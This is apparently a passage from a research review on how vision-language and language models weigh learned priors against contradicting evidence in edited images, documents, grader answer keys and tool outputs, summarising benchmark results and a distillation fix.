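The 17.05% average includes some images that do not contradict what the models had learned. Half of the illusion images are standard versions, for which the usual answer is right. The models answered 23.74% of questions correctly on the modified versions alone, and using that figure would lower the average to about 13%. The patterned grids do not test stored knowledge because Vo and colleagues invented them, and the expected wrong answer comes from neighbouring cells in the same picture. On the other five kinds of image, which do contradict something the models had learned, the models gave the evidence answer 9% of the time and the prior answer 87% of the time.

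Some of the edited details were also hard to see. Accuracy was 0.44% on car logos, which take up little of the picture, and 17.57% on the larger shoe logos. Models counted the stars on flags more accurately than the stripes, which touch one another. People working under a time limit scored between about 45% and 96%, so some images were difficult for them too.

The researchers also asked yes-or-no questions such as "Is this an animal with 4 legs?" The models were right about every ordinary image but only 25.11% of the edited ones. This result is weaker evidence than it seems, because models tend to say yes and the correct answer for every edited image was no.

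Image generators also often get unusual counts wrong, which limits what researchers can test. When Vo and colleagues asked Gemini 2.0 Flash for an Audi with five rings in its logo, it often drew the usual four. In *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026), only 110 of 302 generated images with altered counts (36%) passed review, compared with about 90% of those with altered colours or shapes. The paper also runs ordinary pictures through the image generator to control for traces of editing.

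### Backgrounds, names and longer reasoning

Vo and colleagues suspected that models recognise the subject from its surroundings and then recall the usual count. To test this, they cut animals and logos out of their photographs and redrew the flags, boards and other diagrams without their familiar setting. Average accuracy rose from 17.05% to 38.14%, and the share of expected wrong answers fell from 75.70% to 35.12%.

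All other errors rose from 7.25% to 26.74%. The expected wrong answers fell by 41 percentage points, of which about 21 went to correct answers and 19 to different wrong ones. Without the background, the models relied less on the usual count but still often miscounted. Cropping a picture to an animal's legs both hides the rest of the animal and makes the legs more prominent, so either change could have contributed to the effect.

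In another experiment, the researchers wrote the subject's name on the edited picture, for example "Adidas" on a logo with four stripes, and accuracy fell by two to six points. This fits the idea that a stronger reminder of the subject makes the prior answer more likely, though the effect is small compared with that of the background.

For o3, o4-mini and Grok-4, accuracy rose with the length of the reasoning written before the answer, peaked at about 40%, then fell. The share of expected wrong answers fell as the reasoning grew longer. These are correlations, because each model determined its own reasoning length. Difficult pictures may have led to both longer reasoning and more errors, so the drop in accuracy doesn't show that cutting a model's reasoning short would improve its answers. o3 did no reasoning on 36.1% of the questions.

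Giving o4-mini tools for cropping and zooming raised its accuracy only from 23.18% to 25.08%. It used the tools on 29.66% of the questions. On those questions, its accuracy rose with the time it spent using them.

Asking the models to check their answers, or to rely only on the image, improved their accuracy only marginally. Showing them examples of edited images with correct counts did not help, and some responses expressed doubt that the examples were valid. Molmo and the much smaller Moondream-2B, which were trained specifically to count, did better, with an average accuracy of 36.02%. In the two open model families that the researchers compared, Pixtral and Qwen2.5-VL, larger models gave the expected wrong answer about 1.26 times as often as smaller ones.

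### Smaller counts and newer models

Alzahrani and colleagues' CounterCount collection avoids some of these difficulties. It has 554 matched pairs of original and edited images, covering 379 subjects and 228 kinds of part, such as a rabbit's ears or a cottage's chimney. The counts are mostly small, and people answered nearly all of the questions correctly for both the original and the edited images.

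The researchers tested 16 models: GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, both from the summer of 2026, and 14 open models from the Qwen and Gemma families. On multiple-choice questions, average accuracy was 91.6% with the original images and 49.5% with the edited ones. The models gave the answer that is usually true for 39.1% of the edited images and another wrong answer for 11.4%.

The prior answer accounts for 77% of the errors. Each question offered four options: the evidence answer, the prior answer and two other numbers. If the models had picked at random among the three wrong options whenever they failed to find the right count, the prior answer would have made up only a third of the errors. When the models had to supply a number instead of choosing one, the prior-following rate was almost the same, at 39.3%.

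High accuracy on ordinary images did not predict high accuracy on edited ones. Claude Sonnet 5 had the highest accuracy on the originals, 96.9%, but scored 47.5% on the edited images. The open models Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.8-27B did better on the edited images, with 64.6% and 62.1%. The researchers switched off the models' reasoning and allowed only short answers, so these scores may be lower than the models would reach in normal use.

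In every open family except Gemma 3, larger models gave more evidence answers and fewer prior answers. This trend differs from what Vo and colleagues found in Pixtral and Qwen2.5-VL, so the two results don't support a general rule about size. Both closed models, which are presumably larger than the open ones, scored below the best open models.

Accuracy was 20% for insects and other crawling creatures and 82% for houses and other buildings. The models gave the answer that is usually true for 73% of the edited creatures but only 9% of the edited buildings. They may have learned how many legs an insect has more firmly than how many chimneys a cottage has. But insects and spiders also have more parts to count, and accuracy fell from 69% when the picture showed two of a part to 20% when it showed seven or more.

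Removing a part misled the models far more often than adding one. The prior-following rate was 64–67% for removals, such as a dog with three legs, and 22–36% for additions, such as a cat with three tails. Alzahrani and colleagues suggest that a missing part is easier to overlook. Another possible reason is that ordinary photographs often hide a leg or a wheel, so models may have learned to count hidden parts, which gives the wrong answer when a part is actually missing.

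The size of the addition may also matter. CounterCount often adds several parts at once, as in a giraffe with five heads, while Vo and colleagues added a single leg to each animal. This may partly explain why the models they tested almost never detected the extra leg, although those models were also older.

### Blurring, warnings and reasoning

Alzahrani and colleagues then tried to make the models rely less on the usual count. They report these average changes, in percentage points, for multiple-choice questions about the edited images:

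| Change to the test | Models | Accuracy | Prior-following rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blur everything except the counted parts | All 16 | +4.3 | −4.8 |
| Warn that some images are altered | All 16 | +4.3 | −4.8 |
| Let the model reason before answering | 4 open models | +3.8 | −3.2 |

Blurring makes the subject harder to recognise while leaving its legs or wheels sharp enough to count. The gain from blurring is much smaller than the 21 points that Vo and colleagues obtained by removing backgrounds, but their models started from a much lower score and their editing removed more. A blurred bird keeps its outline, and its sharp feet may be enough to identify it. In 14 of the models, amplifying attention to the counted parts brought a similarly small gain of 3.3 points.

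Adding a warning that counts might be unrealistic, with an instruction to count only what was visible, raised the models' average accuracy to 53.8%. People given the same warning scored 97.8%, almost exactly their score without it. A user who suspects that a picture is unusual can therefore improve accuracy a little by saying so, but most of the errors remain.

Models did about as well when the question replaced the subject's name with a general term, such as "this animal" instead of "this parrot". This is compatible with the drop Vo and colleagues saw after writing "Adidas" on the picture, because they added a name to a question that had none. Alzahrani and colleagues removed the name but left the parrot in view, so the models could still recognise it.

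The reasoning experiment is the most limited of the three. It covers a small and a large model from each of two families, Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4, with one run per model. The researchers allowed up to 16,384 tokens, which is ample for counting a few legs, so the token limit probably does not explain the small gain. The experiment did not include Claude Sonnet 5 or GPT-5.6 Luna, so the result may not apply to them.

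### Boxes, crops and zoom panels

Someone who doubts a count can look more closely, and many AI systems can now crop or enlarge an image before answering. Sun and colleagues tested whether closer views help when the picture contradicts what is usually true. Their collection, PriVE-Bench, has 1,469 edited images in five domains:

- 160 images of objects or animals that lack an expected part
- 256 images with altered counts, such as a bird with the wrong number of wings
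- 455 fashion items with altered logos or monograms
- 348 common objects with an altered colour or other usual attribute
- 250 brain scans in which the tumour region comes from a different type of MRI image

The prompts state the usual fact before asking about the image. Eight models, all from 2025, averaged 75% accuracy on the original images and 38% on the edited ones. On the edited images, they gave the answer that is usually true 59% of the time, most often for counting (77.9%) and fashion (68.4%).

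In a second experiment, called PriVE-Tools, the researchers prepared the closer views themselves. A crop shows only the region around the decisive detail, and a zoom panel shows an enlarged view of it. The table gives each model's results with the edited images alone, then the change in percentage points with whichever of the two views raised its accuracy more or lowered it less:

| Model | Accuracy | Prior-following rate | Better view | Change in accuracy | Change in prior-following rate |
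|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 46.7% | 51.3% | Crop | +4.5 | −4.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 46.6% | 51.0% | Zoom | +11.8 | −10.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 31.6% | 66.2% | Zoom | −1.4 | +1.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 40.3% | 58.8% | Crop | −2.2 | +2.9 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 27.5% | 68.6% | Zoom | +0.5 | −5.8 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 37.5% | 59.7% | Crop | −5.7 | −2.8 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 39.7% | 53.9% | Zoom | −5.2 | +6.6 |
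| Gemma-3-27B | 30.5% | 61.1% | Zoom | −0.7 | +2.8 |

Both closed models, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, improved with either view. Five of the six open models lost accuracy even with whichever view gave the better result. Choosing the better view after the fact slightly overstates accuracy, since some of the difference between two views is chance. With the crop, InternVL3.5-38B gave fewer answers that matched what is usually true, but its other wrong answers increased by more.

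The effect also depended on the type of question. Averaged over the eight models, crops raised accuracy on common objects by 4.4 points. On brain scans, zoom panels raised accuracy by 5.3 points and lowered the prior-following rate by 10.5 points, while other errors rose by the difference. On counting questions, zoom panels lowered accuracy by 3.1 points but were still the best of the views compared. A closer view can reveal a ball's unusual colour, but the model still has to count the wings on an enlarged bird.

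The results for boxes drawn around the decisive region are less complete, because the researchers did not finish those runs for every open model in the fashion and common-object domains. Boxes, crops and zoom panels all mark a region the researchers already knew was important. In practice, a model has to select whether to inspect the image more closely and where, and o4-mini used its tools on fewer than a third of the questions in the test by Vo and colleagues. However, a model with its own tools can inspect an image several times, which these prepared views do not allow.

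Showing the models the original and edited pictures side by side helped more of them. Accuracy rose for seven of the eight, including GPT-5 (7.8 points), Gemma-3-27B (11.4) and Claude Sonnet 4 (only 0.7), and fell by 8 points for Gemma-3-12B. Side-by-side comparison is useful for diagnosis, but a person asking about a photograph rarely has a second copy that differs only in the important detail.

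### Models of late 2026

Newer models do much better on the questions from *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, but they still make many mistakes. *BaseRSI* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, November 2026) tested models on 128 of these questions. Claude Haiku 5.5 answered 62.8% correctly, GPT-6 Luna 50.8% and the open model Qwen3.8-27B 74.7%. The best model in the original test, o4-mini, scored 20.25%. The comparison is rough, because the 128 questions may have a different mix of subjects and question types from the original test. The scores also do not separate errors caused by prior knowledge from other errors.

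Zhang and colleagues mainly aimed to improve Qwen3.8-27B. They had the model propose additions to its own prompts, kept those that helped on test questions, and then changed its weights to produce the same effect without the additions. The two additions they kept were an enlarged view of the image and a written procedure for counting. Accuracy rose from 74.7% to 87.0% with both in the prompt. It reached 91.1% with both built into the weights, and 78.4% with the enlarged view alone.

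Most of the improvement therefore came with the counting procedure, which suggests that a current model can answer most of these questions when made to count step by step. The additions were developed partly by working on other questions in the same collection, so they may help less on other kinds of edited images.

Of the other methods that Zhang and colleagues tried on Qwen3.8-27B, RRSI, which also improves the prompts and tools around a model without changing its weights, scored highest at 83.6%. The rest helped little or lowered the score. Asking the model to reason step by step gave 75.3%. One method for zooming in lowered the score to 60.4% and another gave 72.4%. Sun and colleagues also got poor results when they gave open models closer views. Adding four worked examples lowered the score to 68.0%, but *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* argues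 that examples can help, so the question is unsettled.

Only some of these findings come from current models. The scores above show that Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Qwen3.8-27B still often fail on these questions. CounterCount shows that prior answers made up most of the errors in a group that included Qwen3.8-27B and two closed models from the summer of 2026, but only with reasoning switched off. The effects of removing the background, writing the subject's name on the picture and reasoning for longer were measured on 2025 models, as was the benefit of crops and zoom panels for closed models. The slight benefit of switching reasoning on was measured on four open models, two of them small.

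Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna are not their developers' strongest models, but a broader test gives some evidence about stronger ones. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy. The questions come in groups of four close variants, developed from questions that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong in four attempts.

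The five best models answered 96–98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When a model had to be right across repeated attempts and all the variants in a group, these five averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, identifies the model that scored 92.4% as GPT-6.2 Astra.

Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less with perception than with text. The 73% is a share of the errors, so overall accuracy could still be very high. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a collection of 2,876 visual questions that people find easy, also reports consistent weaknesses.

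*Humanity's First Exam* does not measure how often the strongest models answer from stored knowledge when the picture contradicts it. One of its questions asks how many coffee mugs at the front of an image have no steam rising from them. There is no usual number of such mugs, so a wrong answer shows that the model misread or miscounted the scene. If a model says that a five-legged dog has four legs, the error could also come from memory.

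## Documents that contradict what the model has learned

A vision-language model that counts four legs on a five-legged dog may have failed to detect the extra leg. Such errors are less likely with short texts, because language models rarely misread a name. If a passage names Taiwan as the country's enemy in the First World War and the model still answers Germany, it has probably drawn on memory or on clues left in the passage. Even so, early experiments with documents reached opposite conclusions about whether models follow the document or their memory.

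### Two early results

In 2021 Longpre and colleagues further trained T5, a language model, to answer questions from a retrieved passage. They then replaced the name that answered the question in each passage with a different name. On questions the model had answered correctly before the change, it rarely gave the new name more than half the time. A version trained on Natural Questions, a collection of search queries, still gave the original answer on up to 20% of the questions. A version trained on questions about news articles did so on up to 75%.

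Much of the memorization came from this extra training. The memorization ratio was 29.5% on questions from the training set and 27.1% on new questions whose answers had appeared there, but only 1.5% on new questions whose answers had not. On the training-set questions, the ratio rose from under 15% for a T5 model with 60 million parameters to at least 50% for one with 11 billion.

A search system had chosen the training passages, and some did not contain the answer. When fewer passages contained it, the trained model ignored edited passages more often, probably because it had learned that passages were unreliable. Adding passages with swapped names to the training set cut the ratio on the training questions from 29.5% to 2.6% and raised accuracy on ordinary questions with unfamiliar answers by 7.1 points.

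Two years later, Xie and colleagues tested eight general-purpose models, including ChatGPT and GPT-4, on questions from PopQA, which covers Wikipedia subjects from the famous to the obscure. They did not train the models on these questions. When the researchers swapped names in a passage, the models still tended to keep the prior answer, but the models nearly always followed a new passage that ChatGPT wrote to support the new answer. With two such passages, ChatGPT's memorization ratio was 3.7% and GPT-4's was 8.9%.

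### An attempt to reconcile them

Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, argues that researchers had been comparing results from three different situations:

| Situation | Typical prompt | What mainly decides the answer, on this account |
|---|---|---|
| The document stands alone | A document, then the question | How coherent the document is |
| The model's own answer is also in play | The model answers first, then receives a document that disagrees | How well the model knows the fact |
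| The task names a source | An instruction to use only the document, or only the model's own knowledge | The instruction |

According to this explanation, both early experiments used documents on their own, and their results differed because one used passages made incoherent by swapping a name, while the other used newly written, coherent passages.

Jeripity Venkata tested five models on 450 PopQA questions. Each document was a single sentence with a false answer, such as "The director of Supercock is David Nutter." A second version of the test placed the model's own answer earlier in the conversation, followed by a statement that a new source disagreed. In a third version, which used 100 of the questions, the model was told to use its own knowledge because the document might contain errors. The table shows how often each model gave the false answer. "Obscure" questions are the third whose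 subjects had the fewest Wikipedia page views, and "well-known" questions are the third whose subjects had the most.

| Model | Document alone, obscure | Document alone, well-known | After answering, obscure | After answering, well-known | Told to use own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 98.7% | 95.3% | 71.7% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.3% | 98.7% | 94.6% | 71.0% | 6.1% |
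| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.7% | 97.3% | 96.0% | 94.5% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 97.3% | 94.0% | 64.4% | 43.4% | 70.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 94.7% | 72.0% | 84.6% | 53.8% | 50.6% |

The results support the part about instructions. All five models gave the false answer essentially every time when they were told to use only the document. When they were told to use their own knowledge, the three closed models almost never gave it, but the two open ones still did at least half the time.

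The claim about coherence has much less support, because the experiment never varied coherence. Models almost always followed a bare sentence, even though it lacks the fluency and detail of a convincing passage. Like a newly written passage, the bare sentence contains nothing that points back to the original answer. Leftover clues could therefore explain models' resistance to swapped names just as well as incoherence does. Jeripity Venkata acknowledges that the claim about coherence rests on earlier studies.

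Longpre and colleagues had also trained their model on many of the questions, often with unhelpful passages, whereas Xie and colleagues had not. Jeripity Venkata summarizes the 2021 result as a 47% rate of keeping the prior answer across seven models, but the rate ranged from 1.5% on unfamiliar answers to 50% or more for the largest model on familiar ones. Xie and colleagues' own comparison is better evidence because the same models resisted swapped names but accepted new passages. It shows that the way researchers make the passage matters, though it cannot separate the effect of coherence from that of leftover clues.

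*Three Regimes* also describes a contradiction between a study by Xie and colleagues and a paper it attributes to Augenstein. However, its reference for the Augenstein paper leads to the Xie study. The two findings come from different experiments by the same group and do not conflict.

A model that has already answered may keep its answer because it has learned the fact well, or because it tends to stay consistent with what it has just written. Reminding GPT-5.5 of its answer within the same message had little effect, and it still gave the false answer 98.2% of the time, compared with 84.0% when its answer was in an earlier turn. Jeripity Venkata concludes that the reminder failed to make the model draw on its stored knowledge. But if a null result can always be explained this way, the account becomes hard to refute. Researchers would need a way to tell whether the model is drawing on its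 own answer before they see which answer it gives.

### What the passage contains

In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) gave 31 open models a false sentence, such as "The capital of Poland is London", followed by a question about the capital of Poland. When they replaced the sentence with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens that elaborated the same claim, every model gave the false answer more often. The median increase was 19 percentage points, with a range of 1 to 57.

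Length alone does not explain this. The researchers also tested the bare sentence followed by 128 tokens about plant cells and then the question. The added text raised the share of false answers from 29% to 93% for Pythia-2.8B, an older open model, but lowered it by 28 percentage points for Qwen3-4B and by 39 for the smallest Ministral-3 base model.

Repetition is a more serious alternative explanation to coherence, because a passage that elaborates a claim may also restate it. Giving the Pythia models the false sentence twice brought the share of false answers to 85–97%. The researchers tested repetition only on this family of models, so they did not establish how much of the fuller passage's effect came from repetition.

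A further test shows that a model can give the evidence answer without understanding the evidence. The researchers changed the sentence to "The capital of Poland is not London". This cut the share of answers naming the wrong city by 42 percentage points in the largest Pythia model but made little difference in the smallest, which seems to have been copying the city from the prompt regardless of what the sentence meant.

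A model may not follow an edit even when the wording is plausible. *FIDES* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) tested four open models with 7–8 billion parameters. The models gave the answer in the passage for 67–75% of passages with swapped names or numbers, and for 58–78% of passages in which GPT-4 had rewritten the decisive words and people had checked the result for plausibility. The two older models did worse on the rewritten passages, while the two newer ones did about the same or slightly better. The comparison is loose because the two kinds of passage came with different questions and the researchers had chosen the rewritten ones for strong prior answers.

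In work on fact-checking with real documents that Augenstein summarises, models made more use of documents from fact-checking sites, which tend to be direct and assertive, and of documents worded like the question. They were less faithful to long documents. References to outside sources had little to do with whether a model used a document, which counts somewhat against the idea that the invented passage naming Néma as the capital of France succeeded because it cited an official website.

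### Several passages at once

A search system usually returns more than one document, and some may support what the model already believes. Xie and colleagues varied how many passages supported the prior answer and how many supported the new one. The table gives the memorization ratios on PopQA, including the average over their eight models:

| Passages for the prior answer | Passages for the new answer | Average | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
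|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 5.3% | 3.7% | 8.9% |
| 1 | 2 | 33.0% | 30.0% | 50.3% |
| 1 | 1 | 54.0% | 43.0% | 65.4% |
| 2 | 2 | 64.4% | 63.3% | 75.4% |
| 2 | 1 | 80.8% | 86.2% | 91.0% |
| 2 | 0 | 96.7% | 99.8% | 99.8% |

Most of the rise from the first row to the third reflects the added passage, although the researchers describe it as a strong confirmation bias. When each answer has one passage supporting it, a model with no preference would have a ratio of 50%, and the average was only 54%.

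The influence of memory is easier to see when more of the evidence supports one answer than the other. When the evidence was two to one against the prior answer, that answer was still chosen 33% of the time, while the new answer was chosen only 19% of the time when the evidence was two to one against it. The gap was much wider for GPT-4, which chose the prior answer 50% of the time and the new answer 9% of the time under the same conditions.

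The order of the passages could matter more than any of this. For Llama2-7B, the ratio was 33% when the passage supporting the prior answer came first and 83% when it came second. GPT-4's ratio changed by less than two percentage points. A test that always puts the edited passage in the same place may therefore measure a model's preference for early or late text.

Memory can have almost no effect on a model's answers when the model is given enough passages. In a 2022 experiment that Jeripity Venkata cites, Chen, Zhang and Choi gave models 50 to 100 passages per question, and the memorization ratio stayed below 3.6%.

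Even an irrelevant passage can keep a model from giving an answer it has learned. When Xie and colleagues gave ChatGPT one such passage, it chose the answer it had earlier given from memory only 9.8% of the time and "uncertain" 72.0% of the time. Llama2-7B usually gave an answer taken from the passage.

### Well-known facts and changing facts

Models are generally less likely to change their answers about subjects that appear often in their training data. In *Three Regimes*, after the five models had given their own answers, each unit increase in the logarithm of a subject's page views lowered the odds of switching to the false answer by 31–40%. The evidence was weakest for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which nearly always switched. Xie and colleagues gave GPT-4 one passage supporting each side, and its memorization ratio reached 80% for the most popular subjects.

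Fouilhé and colleagues found this pattern in 17 of their 31 models. They measured familiarity by how often a country's name appears in ordinary text. Qwen3-32B, the largest model they tested, showed no relation. They suggest that a model trained on enough text may learn even rare facts firmly. Their measure may also be a poor guide to what Qwen's training data contained.

Popularity is only a proxy for what the model knows. The small models in the same study could not name the author of any book they were asked about, so they had no correct answer to keep when a prompt supplied a false one. The same effect appears within a single model, Llama 4 Maverick. When Jeripity Venkata reminded it of its earlier answer, it switched to the supplied false answer on 83% of the questions it had first got wrong and 57% of those it had got right.

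Studies of facts that change over time have given contradictory results. Augenstein's group found that documents moved models less on facts that change over time or are in dispute than on facts that never change. One might expect the opposite, with a model giving way more readily on who holds an office than on where a city lies. A fact's changeability predicted resistance better than its popularity did.

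Jeripity Venkata tried to reproduce this by counting how often people had edited each subject's entry in Wikidata, a public database of facts. Once popularity was taken into account, the counts had no relation to whether models switched answers. The test was weak because the questions were mostly about settled matters, such as who directed a film, and an edit to a person's entry may have nothing to do with the fact in question.

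The study of graders described below suggests the opposite of Augenstein's result, since its models deferred more readily to the text they were given when the facts were fast-changing. Either result is plausible. When a fact keeps changing, a model may learn the current answer only weakly, so that a document easily displaces it, or it may learn several answers well, and these then compete with the document. The studies also used different tasks and measures, so the question remains open.

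### What the task asks for

Changing the instruction had the largest effect in *Three Regimes*, lowering the rate of false answers by 29–94 points while the document stayed the same. But following the instruction can still be difficult. Jeripity Venkata cites work by Kaiser Sun, Fan Bai and Mark Dredze in which GPT-5.2 scored 89.2% on tasks that called for its own knowledge, but 33.7% when the prompt contained a plausible document that contradicted that knowledge.

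Small changes in wording can matter almost as much as an explicit instruction. Fouilhé and colleagues gave Qwen3-14B a false sentence about a country's capital. When they then asked for the capital in a question-and-answer format, the model never gave the one it had learned in training. When the prompt instead ended with "Of course, the capital of [country] is" for the model to complete, it gave the learned answer 95% of the time. For Qwen3-32B, the rate rose from 2% to 95%.

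"Of course" may suggest that the writer wants the commonly known answer, so part of this change could be sensible. The researchers also gave the models plain text without the formatting that chat models normally receive, which may have made them more erratic than in ordinary use. But a memorization ratio from a single prompt is a poor description of a model.

Larger models in this study tended to give the prior answer more often, as Longpre and colleagues had found. A model's family and training also mattered. Training the base models to act as assistants lowered the average share of prior answers by 12.7 points in Qwen3 but raised it by 20.9 points in Ministral-3 Instruct. Perez (2026), in *Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs*, found a similar pattern in a related task. Models received a description of a neighbourhood and a user's false claim that the description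 refuted, and their resistance to the claim varied more by family and generation than by size.

### Better answers with less use of the document

Xu and colleagues reported a case in which training made a model more accurate and less responsive to its documents at the same time. They studied *on-policy distillation*, in which a small student model writes its own answers and a larger teacher model provides feedback on them. Student and teacher see the same question and document. At each point in the student's answer, the training compares the probabilities that the two models give to every possible next token *w*:

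loss = Σ P_student(*w*) × ln [P_student(*w*) ÷ P_teacher(*w*)]

The loss is zero when the two sets of probabilities match, so training pushes the student towards the teacher.

The main experiment used a Qwen3 student with 4 billion parameters, a teacher with 30 billion, and questions about scientific papers from a collection called QASPER. The last column of the table shows a modified method that the researchers developed as a repair:

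| Measure | Before training | Standard distillation | Distillation with paired documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on original papers | 49.0% | 52.4% | 51.9% |
| Accuracy on paraphrased papers | 48.7% | 51.9% | 51.6% |
| Accuracy on edited papers | 44.5% | 39.2% | 42.7% |
| Correct refusals when the evidence is missing | 22.0% | 14.4% | 19.1% |
| Bypass rate | 20.1% | 35.8% | 25.9% |
| Claims in the response that the paper supports | 69.8% | 57.0% | 65.4% |

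An evaluation on only the original papers would have made the training run look successful. Accuracy rose by 3.4 points on those papers but fell by 5.3 points on the edited ones, a difference of 8.7 points (95% confidence interval 5.1 to 12.4).

The student kept its correct original answer after the edit on about 10 of every 100 questions before training (0.201 × 49.0) and about 19 after standard distillation (0.358 × 52.4). The rise in the bypass rate is therefore not a side effect of its changing denominator.

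The student's gain in accuracy carried over to control versions in which the papers were paraphrased, and most of it remained when the researchers inserted irrelevant paragraphs. The student had therefore not simply become sensitive to any change in the text. But when the researchers deleted the decisive passage, it reported less often that the paper did not contain the answer. It had become more likely to answer when the evidence was missing, as well as to give answers that the evidence contradicted.

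The damage was greatest where the student already favoured the original answer before seeing any paper. The researchers divided the questions into four equal groups by the strength of that preference and measured the bypass rate in each:

| | Weakest preference | Second quarter | Third quarter | Strongest preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 12% | 16% | 21% | 29% |
| Standard distillation | 17% | 24% | 34% | 49% |
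| Distillation with paired documents | 14% | 19% | 25% | 35% |

Distillation added 5 points in the weakest group and 20 in the strongest. Other kinds of training had smaller effects in the same direction. Training on correct answers alone raised the overall bypass rate to 23.7%, and training on the teacher's written reasoning raised it to 29.6%.

Xu and colleagues use a simple model to show why ordinary training data cannot prevent this. Let *u* be the strength of the student's preference for the original answer and *v* the strength of the document's influence, and suppose that only two answers are possible. Then:

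P(original answer | original document) = σ(*u* + *v*)

P(original answer | edited document) = σ(*u* − *v*)

Here σ(*z*) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*z*)), which turns any number into a probability. Given the original document, a student with *u* = 1 and *v* = 2 gives the original answer with probability 0.95, and so does one with *u* = 2 and *v* = 1. Training that pairs each question with only one document therefore cannot distinguish between them. After the edit, the first student keeps the original answer with probability 0.27 and the second with 0.73. This explains how training could fail to penalise the shift towards memory, but not why distillation caused it.

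The repair is to train on matched pairs, so that a student cannot succeed by ignoring the documents. The researchers distil on both documents in each pair and add a penalty unless the student prefers each document's answer to the other's by a set margin:

penalty = max(0, *m* − [score of this document's answer − score of the other document's answer])

An answer's score is its average log-probability per token, and the margin *m* is 0.2. This method recovered 66% of the lost accuracy on edited papers and kept 85% of the gain on the originals. In tests with a second set of papers and a smaller student, it recovered 54% to 62% of the lost accuracy. The bypass rate remained above its starting point, most clearly on the questions where the student's initial preference was strongest.

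The student did even better when the researchers showed the teacher, but not the student, the exact words that determined each answer. It reached 60.6% on the original papers and 52.6% on the edited ones, and its bypass rate fell to 14.8%. This suggests that the student had done worse before partly because the teacher had not found the right passage itself. The method needs people to mark the decisive words in every training document, which would be costly at scale. The students were also small models, so the results do not show how common the problem is in the strongest ones.

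### Graders that overrule the answer key

Language models often grade other models' answers by comparing them with a reference answer. The reference is the evidence the grader is given and is supposed to follow. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether 13 models follow the reference when it contradicts what they have learned.

For each question, they prepared the original reference, a false one, and a candidate answer to match each. A grader should accept a candidate that matches the reference it has been given and reject the other. The table shows accuracy for five of the graders when the false reference was a random name or term of the same type. SciQ consists of school-level science questions:

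| Grader | SciQ, original reference | SciQ, false reference | PopQA, original reference | PopQA, false reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% | 98.0% | 70.9% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 96.0% | 36.2% | 99.2% | 85.7% |
| Qwen3-30B | 98.6% | 49.3% | 99.5% | 86.5% |
| Qwen3-30B with reasoning | 99.0% | 85.2% | 99.7% | 97.8% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% | 99.7% | 99.3% |

A grader that rejected every candidate would score 50%. The most common error was to reject a candidate that matched the false reference, even though grading it correctly only required comparing two answers. When the researchers chose a new reference that agreed with the grader's own mistaken belief, the loss of accuracy almost disappeared. The graders could therefore do the task with a changed reference, but a conflict with their beliefs disrupted their grading.

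More plausible false references caused smaller losses. GPT-4o scored 77.1% on SciQ with the more plausible references and 49.8% with random ones. Losses were also smaller on questions about fast-changing facts, but larger when the false reference was a famous person. Longpre and colleagues found the opposite effect of fame on familiar questions, where their model accepted popular substitutes more readily than obscure ones. The tasks may explain the difference, because a model answering a question has to produce the name, while a grader only has to judge it and may more easily recognise that a famous name is wrong.

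Instructions helped only partly. Telling GPT-4o more firmly to follow the reference reduced its loss on SciQ from 48.7 to 34.1 points, but asking it to reason step by step increased the loss to 66.2 points. The step-by-step prompt increased the loss on three of the four question sets when the references were random, though it helped when they were plausible. GPT-5 and Qwen3-30B with reasoning, which are trained to reason, did much better than GPT-4o did when asked to reason, so the problem may be much smaller in current graders of that kind.

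A grading model's prior knowledge can also distort the results of conflict tests, because their correct answers contradict common knowledge by design. A grader trained on text saying that dogs have four legs may mark "five" as wrong even when it matches the answer key, which would make the tested model look less responsive to evidence than it is. Researchers can reduce this risk by using a program to match answers where possible and by checking the grading model's accuracy on conflict items separately from ordinary ones.

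## Tool outputs that contradict what the model can work out

In a document test, the edited text is already in the prompt, whereas an agent with tools decides whether to call a tool, writes the search terms or code, and can call again if an output looks wrong. On many tasks, such as arithmetic, it can also work out the answer itself and compare. This gives it more ways to catch a bad output, but it may also never call the tool and so never see the contradicting evidence.

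*ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) tested 19 models on 750 tasks in fields such as finance and medicine, each with an invented tool output that contradicts the value a model has probably learned. Answers counted as correct if they followed the tool's output. Depending on the model, 11.8–28.5% of tasks ended with no valid tool call. Calling the tool and then ignoring its result was less common, occurring in under 6% of tasks for 17 of the 19 models.

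### How often agents adopt corrupted outputs

In September 2026 Yang and colleagues published the largest of these tests, in which following the tool counts as a failure. They ran 14 models on 418 factual questions with a web search, 45 documents with a summarising sub-agent, and 300 arithmetic problems with a program that runs code. Each tool had at least two levels of corruption. The averages across the 14 models were:

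| Tool | Corruption | Adoption rate | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | A plausible false answer | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Web search | An invented name or absurd number | 36.9% | 26.8% |
| Web search | The answer to a different question | 12.6% | 6.6% |
| Sub-agent | A false claim replaces a main claim | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Sub-agent | A false claim joins the true ones | 27.3% | 19.9% |
| Code | An error of 1–100% | 35.5% | 33.5% |
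| Code | An error of 101–10,000% | 24.5% | 22.7% |

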